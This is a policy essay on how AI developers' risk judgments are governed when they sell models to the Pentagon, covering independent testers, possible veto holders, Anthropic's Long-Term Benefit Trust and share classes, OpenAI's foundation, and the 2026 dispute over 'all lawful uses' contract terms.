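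The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that hacks well is useful to it. That interest can conflict with public safety. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in 2017. By then someone had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw, and criminals and foreign governments used it that spring in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and global shipping. The agency may have gained intelligence worth the risk, but the public had no say in the decision. Because of this conflict, it is important that the executive order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives for testing.

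The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But the Pentagon would choose the centers and already pays several of them, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The plan would therefore protect assessments more from developers' influence than from the Pentagon's.

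The Pentagon also has an independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the position in 1983 because it suspected the armed services of testing too leniently the weapons they wanted. A major weapons program can't enter full production until the director has reported to the Defense Secretary and Congress on whether it works in realistic conditions. The report is published but isn't binding, so the secretary may go ahead even if it is unfavorable. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. A $200 million AI prototype is also too small to trigger the reporting requirement automatically. Even with more staff, the office would mostly examine whether a model helps American troops, and would have less reason to examine what happens if someone else gets it.

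Military bodies can regulate themselves strictly. The US Navy oversees the safety of its own nuclear reactors and has run them since the 1950s without a reported reactor accident. But a reactor accident would kill the Navy's own sailors. If the military capabilities a model provides spread to criminals or lead to a careless strike, the victims are mostly other people, so a military buying AI has a weaker reason to be careful.

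Britain's AI Security Institute, the natural comparison, sits in the science ministry, has about eight times CAISI's budget, and publishes tests of leading American models. It can't block a release, and it depends on developers for early access. It works with British defense scientists, and Britain's armed forces also buy AI, so it has some conflict of interest, but it gains nothing when the Pentagon renews a contract. Its main limitation in assessing an American military model is that it can't examine what the Pentagon won't share.

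### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Even a willing regulator may not have enough people to do the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that aircraft designs are safe, deals with this by letting manufacturers' own staff make many of the findings under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

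The 737 MAX showed the danger of a regulator delegating certification work to the manufacturer. The FAA first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it did so in both fatal crashes.

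In September 2020, a House committee that investigated the crashes reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot had described the result as catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. It also documented cases in which employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of safety concerns but didn't pass them on.

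Those employees had legal duties to the government, but Boeing set their pay. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a finding, and respondents who felt pressure may still have resisted it.

More government staff would not have fixed every problem. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. A regulator that measures its success by how quickly it serves manufacturers can lose its independence even if it receives no money from them.

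Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Company managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review certain critical design assumptions itself before delegating the related findings. The law also barred bonuses to FAA officials for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

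The reform helped but did not remove the dependence. In 2024 the expert panel that found a "disconnect" in Boeing's safety culture also examined the delegated unit. Boeing had changed the unit's reporting lines, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through the company's control of salaries and of the ranking used to decide who is furloughed first.

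The FAA can take delegated powers back, which may be the most useful part of the system. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It returned some of this work in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer's staff run routine tests, repeat some of them, and withdraw the privilege if its results differed from the developer's. It should handle borderline cases like Lab X's itself, along with any test of military uplift. The threat of withdrawal would be credible only if the regulator had enough competent staff to take over the testing.

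### Who could hold a veto?

When a developer builds a custom model for the Pentagon, both sides usually want the delivery to go ahead. The buyer can already refuse a bad product, so a separate veto is useful only if the person holding it belongs to neither side, can see classified results, can act before the delivery date, and is accountable to someone for mistakes.

| Candidate | Independence from the buyer | Clearance | Speed | Accountability |
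|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator | Moderate; the president controls both | Possible with cleared staff | Weeks, if well staffed | Courts and Congress |
| Inspector general | Moderate; the president can remove one | Good, with exceptions | Months for a typical audit | Reports to Congress |
| Congressional body | Strong | Good, if agencies cooperate | Usually months | Congress |
| Panel of allied institutes | Strong, though allies buy AI too | Poor for US secrets | Uncertain | Weak toward Americans |
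| Court-like board | Strong, if members have secure terms | Good | Days or weeks | Written rulings and appeals |

A civilian regulator has the best precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same separation for AI would place safety decisions outside any department that buys the models or promotes their sale. Legal independence has limits, though. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the nuclear commissioners, despite a law that allows removal only for specified causes.

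Inspectors general are poorly suited to hold a veto over releases. They investigate waste and misconduct in their own departments, and the law bars them from running programs so that they don't audit their own decisions. The Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some sensitive national security matters, provided he informs Congress. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. An inspector general could still usefully investigate afterward whether a contract deadline had affected a test.

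A body that answers to Congress, such as GAO, would be the most independent of the Pentagon, but there is a constitutional obstacle to letting it block a release. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove, and blocking a product is almost certainly such a power. GAO could still examine classified tests and publish an opinion.

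Allied institutes could compare results and make it harder for any one government to suppress a finding. But the United States would probably not let foreign officials block a weapon it wants, or show them how the weapon works. The institutes' advice would be most useful on public models, before anyone trains a military version.

A court-like board could decide quickly and give written reasons. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges rule in secret on national security wiretaps, shows that such a body can handle classified cases quickly. But its judges mostly hear from one side, which can weaken their review. From 1979 through 2012, the court refused 11 of about 34,000 applications. That may partly reflect careful preparation, and the judges often ask for changes. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in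 applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges had approved every application. An AI board would need its own technical staff and someone whose job was to argue against release.

For military versions, Congress could also create a board that can make recommendations but not veto a release. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants that make nuclear weapons. The board's staff have clearances, and the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations and sign the reasons for any rejection. For Lab X, a similar board could recommend a five-week delay, and the Defense Secretary would have to respond before taking delivery. The military would still be in charge of its own weapons, but it would be harder to ignore a warning quietly.

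### The case against a veto

A veto can create a larger conflict of interest than the one it is supposed to control. Suppose Lab X earns $20 billion a year and expects its new model to add 10% to revenue. A 30-day hold would cost it

$20 billion × 0.10 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $164 million,

or most of the ceiling of its two-year defense contract. An official who can impose that delay has more influence over Lab X than the contract does. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions from developers. In Lab X's case, the concession might be a lower price for the Pentagon or a model that refuses fewer military requests. The official would never need to mention the contract.

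Even an honest regulator can make harmful mistakes. It may block a model that hospitals need to find flaws in their software, while attackers use an unrestricted foreign model. People harmed by a bad approval are also easier to identify than people harmed by a delay, so officials who fear blame have a reason to be too strict. Unclear rules do further harm. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's case-by-case interventions as a source of major uncertainty for the industry.

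Deadlines would limit the delay, but they can damage the review. Congress has set target dates for US drug approvals since 1992. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the pattern is real, a 30-day limit on AI testing could rush decisions just as Lab X's renewal date does.

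These objections apply most strongly to the current arrangement, in which officials can hold up a model without published criteria or a deadline to explain why. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An override would have to be an ordinary law that the president could veto, because the Supreme Court struck down simpler legislative vetoes in 1983. Court review is more practical. A judge could ask for the test results and strike down a hold that had no technical basis.

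Court review works less well when officials approve a model than when they block one. A developer has a strong reason to sue if its model is blocked. If officials approve a dangerous military version, the developer and the Pentagon are both content, and few others know enough to bring a case or can show the injury that federal courts require. Congress would have to give someone the right to appeal an approval, such as a public advocate with a security clearance.

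## Do public-benefit and trust structures protect risk judgments from revenue?

Until Congress creates a public advocate with the right to appeal a dangerous approval, Lab X's executives mostly decide whether to deliver a military version of its model. They answer to the company's directors, who answer to whoever elects them. At most companies that is the stockholders, who generally want revenue. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a body with a mission other than profit chooses most or all of the directors.

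### What Delaware law asks of a board

Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A court will uphold the directors' balance if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict, and didn't make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

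Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict under this test, so a director is still "disinterested" when she votes on a model the Pentagon wants, even if her shares would lose value should the company displease the Pentagon.

The law permits the board of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) to forgo defense revenue but doesn't require it to. Suppose Lab X is a PBC whose board has read the safety team's report and heard from outside experts. The board could give up the $200 million contract so that the second round of tests can go ahead, or it could release the model with its score of 57. A stockholder who sued over either decision would almost certainly lose.

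Directors of ordinary companies can also turn down a contract if they have a plausible business reason, so PBC status changes little there. It matters more when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, their duty to stockholders required them to accept his offer because it was so high. A PBC's directors could have weighed their doubts about him against the price.

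Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. Someone harmed by a model would not, because the statute says that directors owe no enforceable duty to the affected public. The people who can sue over a reckless defense sale are therefore people who profit from it. Companies can also shield directors from paying damages for striking the wrong balance, so the most likely remedy is a court order to change course.

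Public-benefit corporations must report to their stockholders every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. Nobody outside the company has to check the report unless the charter requires it.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Since 2020, Delaware has required only the board's approval and a simple majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires a larger majority. xAI, which incorporated in Nevada under a similar law, dropped its benefit status in May 2024, and the public learned of it from CNBC more than a year later.

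### Anthropic's five classes of stock

PBC law gives directors so much discretion that it matters a great deal who chooses them. As late as October 22, 2026, the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) were still secret. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque and said it could fill the board and block important decisions. Four days later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and had to explain how it is controlled. The offering closed on November 20.

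The company now has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
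| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |

Ordinary investors therefore can't choose a director against the founders' wishes. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Large suppliers can't either. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, although suppliers' contracts give them other kinds of leverage.

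The founders' 50.1% doesn't shrink when the company issues more Class A stock. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, the votes generally follow those of the Class A holders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The extra votes lapse once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share.

These arrangements keep impatient investors out of board elections, but executives can also want to protect defense revenue. Founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board and own ordinary stock besides their special share. The trust's members have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can affect a borderline score mainly by choosing directors who would ask about it.

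The offering may have protected Anthropic's judgment more simply, by giving it a lot of money. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement is capped at $200 million, or 0.17% of that amount. But Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 30, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. It can easily afford to lose a defense contract, but a long delay to a major commercial model would hurt it financially.

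Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. If such a delay would cause a crisis, the power to pause isn't worth much.

### A majority with a vacant seat

Four of seven seats is the smallest possible majority, and the trust hasn't always filled all four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the charter in force before the offering, lists three trust-elected directors as of October 7: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined on April 14, so the trust had its full four directors for only a few weeks that spring.

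While the seat was empty, the board had six members, three of them chosen by the trust. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a release and the other three had not, he could have made the decision. There is no public sign that this happened. But because the trust's purpose is to elect a majority of the board, it should treat a vacancy as urgent, and this one lasted at least four months.

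One of the trust's four seats has additional approval requirements, according to Sharma. Anyone who can withhold that approval could delay the appointment that gives the trust its majority.

### Who could end the trust?

In 2023, Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust with what it calls a "failsafe", which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company said publicly that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but gave no percentage. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

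The prospectus cover describes the trust's right to elect a majority of the board but doesn't mention the vote that lets other stockholders override the trust. The charter that loops read didn't contain this mechanism, so it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus.

Which votes count toward the supermajority matters even more than the percentage required. If it is a share of all general votes, outside investors can't reach it without the founders, because investors hold at most 49.9% of those votes. The founders could reach a hypothetical 75% threshold with another 24.9 points, or about half the Class A votes, and they and their employees already hold a good deal of that class. If the founders' special share doesn't count, investors have a much better chance of reaching the threshold.

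*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people whose judgment the trust is supposed to check can remove this safeguard. They are also the most likely to know whether the trustees had made a serious mistake, which is a reasonable argument for giving them the power. But in a dispute over a military release, both groups would hold stock whose value the decision could affect.

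It is much harder to enforce the trust than to sue over the PBC balance. Sharma reports that outside stockholders need at least 10% of the relevant voting power, held for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares owned by trustees. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's public benefit fund together hold about 34.5% of the stock without votes. At the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation that Vonk cites, a tenth of the rest is worth about

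0.10 × (1 − 0.345) × $1,500 billion ≈ $98 billion.

Very few investors could put together a stake that size. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. So if executives ignored the trust's rights and the founders backed them, the trustees would probably have to go to court themselves.

### The trustees and what reaches them

The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic published its prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and elect their own successors. Unlike almost everyone else with power over Anthropic, they have no financial interest in it, so they lose no money when its stock falls.

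Several of Anthropic's trustees have worked closely with government. Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025, the day after Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose donors have included defense contractors. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, has since joined.

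These three trustees are experienced and independent-minded, but none is known for technical work on AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They would probably find it easier to spot a conflict of interest than a badly designed test.

Two earlier trustees had more technical knowledge, and both left because of other jobs. Jason Matheny heads RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute and is now on the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). By Matheny's standard, Fontaine, who runs a think tank with defense donors, should at least sit out decisions about military customers. No one has shown that his position has affected anything the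 trust has done.

Trustees can act only on the information they receive. The charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A $200 million defense contract doesn't obviously fall under either. Installing a model on a classified network might count as a transfer or as an ordinary license. Anthropic's earlier safety policy also had executives share their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the trust before release.

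At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on a risk assessment. But according to Sharma, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

That rule could matter for defense sales because the most natural justification for a risky military product is that a rival will supply it otherwise. Under the rule, executives have to put a version of that argument before people with no stake in the sale. They could avoid this requirement by arguing instead that the model's risk is low in absolute terms, which Lab X's executives could do simply by noting that 57 is less than 60.

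Anthropic's filing also describes a board committee on safety and risk that helps oversee the security and safety of the company's models. Accounts of the filing don't mention the committee having the power to halt releases, which the SSC has.

### OpenAI's foundation and the firing of Sam Altman

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the PBC, can replace them, and can veto major transactions. OpenAI's stockholders have no equivalent of Anthropic's failsafe. If the company's directors broke the rule that they consider only the mission in safety decisions and approved a military model for revenue, the foundation could dismiss them.

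In practice, the foundation's board would mostly be dismissing its own members, because the two boards overlap so heavily. Someone who had voted for the release as a company director would have to change her mind as a foundation director. The power to dismiss directors is useful against a rogue minority, but much less useful against a mistake that most of the board shares.

An earlier OpenAI board did use its power against management. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. At the time, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary in which investors had bought stakes. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

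Observers still disagree about how much the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Sam Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the next board concluded that the firing came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. Both accounts could be true, because inaccurate information about safety could have caused the breakdown in trust.

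OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale would have let them sell at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Many may simply have thought the board was wrong, and its poor explanation did little to persuade them otherwise. A board's formal control therefore does little to protect a company's mission if the staff side with management.

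### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry that people like Anthropic's trustees may be too bold, whereas most critics expect them to be too timid. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Because these guardians answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well, Fried and Reiter argue, they may harm investors and the mission at the same time.

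The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven, including nine independent directors who chose their own colleagues. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

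In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement because the licensee also sold its ice cream in territories Israel had occupied since 1967. Customers boycotted Ben & Jerry's in response, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever fought in court. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the sales became harder to stop than they had been before the directors tried to end them.

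Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis. The board nearly destroyed the company, and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less likely to have a similar crisis, because stockholders can remove its guardians. They also accept the drawback that guardians who fear removal are more likely to do too little.

The evidence for Fried and Reiter's theory is thin, because they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind. Two failures in three cases are statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The three are also very different. A dispute over where to sell ice cream reveals little about how trustees would handle a disputed risk assessment. In that dispute, Fried and Reiter argue, the directors had strayed from the company's historical mission. Fried has served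 as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Their account of the damage is also open to question. They note that Unilever lost billions in market value during the fight and that its chief executive resigned. But investors also hated Unilever's unsuccessful £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022, so the ice cream dispute can't fully explain either the loss or the resignation.

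The Ben & Jerry's board had some success before 2021. The board says it objected in 2008 to closing a Vermont plant, and Unilever kept the plant open. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. If Anthropic's trustees talked executives out of a bad defense contract, outsiders would probably never hear of it, whereas a public fight would make headlines, so any list of known cases will overrepresent failures.

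An owner with enough lawyers and patience can also weaken a board that looks permanent on paper, as later happened at Ben & Jerry's. Its board members could supposedly be removed only at the request of their own majority. But in April 2025, Reuters reported that Unilever was threatening to cut off money to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, some of whose trustees also sat on the board. That December, after Unilever had spun off its ice cream business, Ben & Jerry's set new term limits and ousted the board's chair.

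Trustees who intervene too much could also distort a risk assessment. A trustee who disliked military work might push for a high danger rating on weak evidence because it seemed a more respectable way to stop a sale than saying she opposed it. Separating the decision to sell from the risk assessment would help, because trustees could then refuse a customer openly on ethical grounds while the safety team reported the score it found.

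Fried and Reiter mention in passing that if only one or two companies have guardians, rivals without them will take the business those companies refuse. This may be their most relevant point for military sales, and something similar might happen if only careful developers disclosed their contracts. Refusing the business could still keep a company's own risk assessment honest.

### Guardians who do too little

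*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the more common criticism, that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may inevitably drift toward profit. It calls employees who are paid in stock "superstakeholders" because they can pressure the company from inside and gain when its value rises. They did both during OpenAI's crisis. Fried and Reiter count the same episode as a case of guardians doing too much. Both readings fit the facts, because the board acted drastically and then gave way to people with a financial interest in the company.

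For risk assessment, drift seems a more likely danger than a dramatic overreach like the Ben & Jerry's boycott, because it can happen without anyone acting, while overreach requires a majority of guardians willing to start a public fight. Trustees could read a reassuring report in good faith before each release and never learn that an evaluator had wanted five more weeks.

Anthropic's answer to this criticism starts from a weakness in PBC law, which lets directors consider the public but lets only stockholders vote them out. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it wanted a structure that would make directors accountable for balancing profit against the public benefit in its most consequential decisions. A trust that chooses some of the directors gives those directors a reason to care what disinterested people think.

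*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, makes a similar case. It describes the trust as a modest experiment that adjusts the ordinary PBC form, and defends the failsafe because nobody can get such a new design right the first time. This defense is sensible for a young company but less convincing now that Anthropic is one of the most valuable companies in the world, because a failsafe meant to correct mistakes can also remove a trust that is working as intended.

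The designers have a good argument against critics who want trustees to approve every model. A trust that ran the company's daily business would need a large staff, would share responsibility for the sales plan, and would soon think like management. The current trust gives up detailed knowledge to stay independent. It could recover some of that knowledge by hiring a few analysts or by getting findings directly from METR's embedded evaluators rather than through executives.

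### What research on mission-owned companies measures

Many businesses have a charitable owner, especially in Denmark, where foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and hundreds of smaller companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. A patient owner might give an AI developer more room to miss a customer's deadline, but managers who rarely lose their jobs may also find it easier to ignore a warning.

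Another study is relevant to OpenAI's overlapping boards. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, measured how separate a foundation was from the company it owned, for instance by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies did better financially when the two were more separate. This doesn't prove that separation caused the better results, since a well-run company may need less attention from its foundation. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that a foundation oversees a company best by filling the company's board with its own directors.

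Fried and Reiter point out that these foundations mostly want what investors want. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out most of the drug company's independent directors in a dispute over how quickly to fix a struggling business. That shows a foundation can replace a board, but not that it would do so to protect an unprofitable safety judgment.

Evidence on PBCs is more limited still. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in them, so the legal form doesn't deter investors. That doesn't show whether it changes what companies do. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had published the annual report their state's law required. Most were tiny firms that may not have known about the rule, so they are weak evidence about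 a company with Anthropic's lawyers. But the result does show that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody enforces it.

None of this research measures whether owners with a mission produce more honest risk assessments. The closest evidence comes from American hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays a hospital more for a pneumonia patient if staff classify the infection as one of the more serious kinds, which often requires judgment. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Silverman and Skinner tracked the share of pneumonia patients in the highest-paying category from 1989 to 1996.

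| Type of hospital | Increase in the best-paid category |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit throughout | 10 percentage points |
| For-profit throughout | 23 percentage points |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 percentage points |

Hospitals didn't choose their ownership at random, and some of the increase may reflect sicker patients or better records. But the sharp rise at hospitals that converted suggests that ownership, or the managers who come with it, can affect judgments that are supposed to be purely technical. Nonprofit hospitals also moved toward the better-paid category, but more slowly.

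*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2002) found that nonprofit hospitals in California responded more strongly to a financial incentive where they had more for-profit competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google and xAI, neither of which has a trust or a foundation in charge. Anthropic and OpenAI are also less protected from financial pressure than a nonprofit hospital, which has no stockholders and can't pay its staff in shares. Any benefit from their ownership structures is therefore likely to be smaller than the difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals.

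## Did these structures matter when the Pentagon pressed developers in 2026?

Hospital billing is a rough guide to how ownership affects an AI developer under pressure. A closer test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted the same contract term from several developers with very different owners. Anthropic refused the term, and OpenAI signed.

### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military for about two years under a usage policy that restricted what it could be used for. Military users could analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks with it, but the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these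 limits or directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, chief executive Dario Amodei traded emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, which extended the demand to all suppliers.

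Amodei justified the limit on autonomous weapons by writing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could have grave consequences. For the surveillance limit, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

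The government argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the military fights. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

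That worry is practical as well as constitutional. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. But a company that declines to sell its product for two purposes isn't giving the military orders, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's own lawyers would also decide much of what counts as "lawful," particularly on surveillance, where Anthropic complained that the law had fallen behind.

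### The ultimatum

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 and made two contradictory threats. He might designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, or declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The formal letter reached the company on March 4. That morning Michael, who had written the memo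 justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own deal on the evening of February 27. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that negotiations had begun only that Wednesday. The agreement allowed the model to be used for "all lawful purposes". Under its terms, the model would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and any handling of private information would comply with a list of existing surveillance laws.

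OpenAI insisted that its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's original one. It would run its own safety software, place its own engineers with the military, and keep the model in the cloud instead of installing it on weapons.

The wording differs mainly in who can change the limit. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited autonomous killing even if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI's clause prohibits only what law and policy forbid, and the Pentagon writes the policy. OpenAI claimed that its contract locked in the current rules, but thezvi found that almost all legal opinions disagreed.

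The following Monday, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and he announced amendments. One stated that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and another extended this to personal data bought from commercial sellers. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But he also showed how a hostile lawyer could get around it by arguing that searching location records the government had already bought isn't "surveillance", which in surveillance law means intercepting communications.

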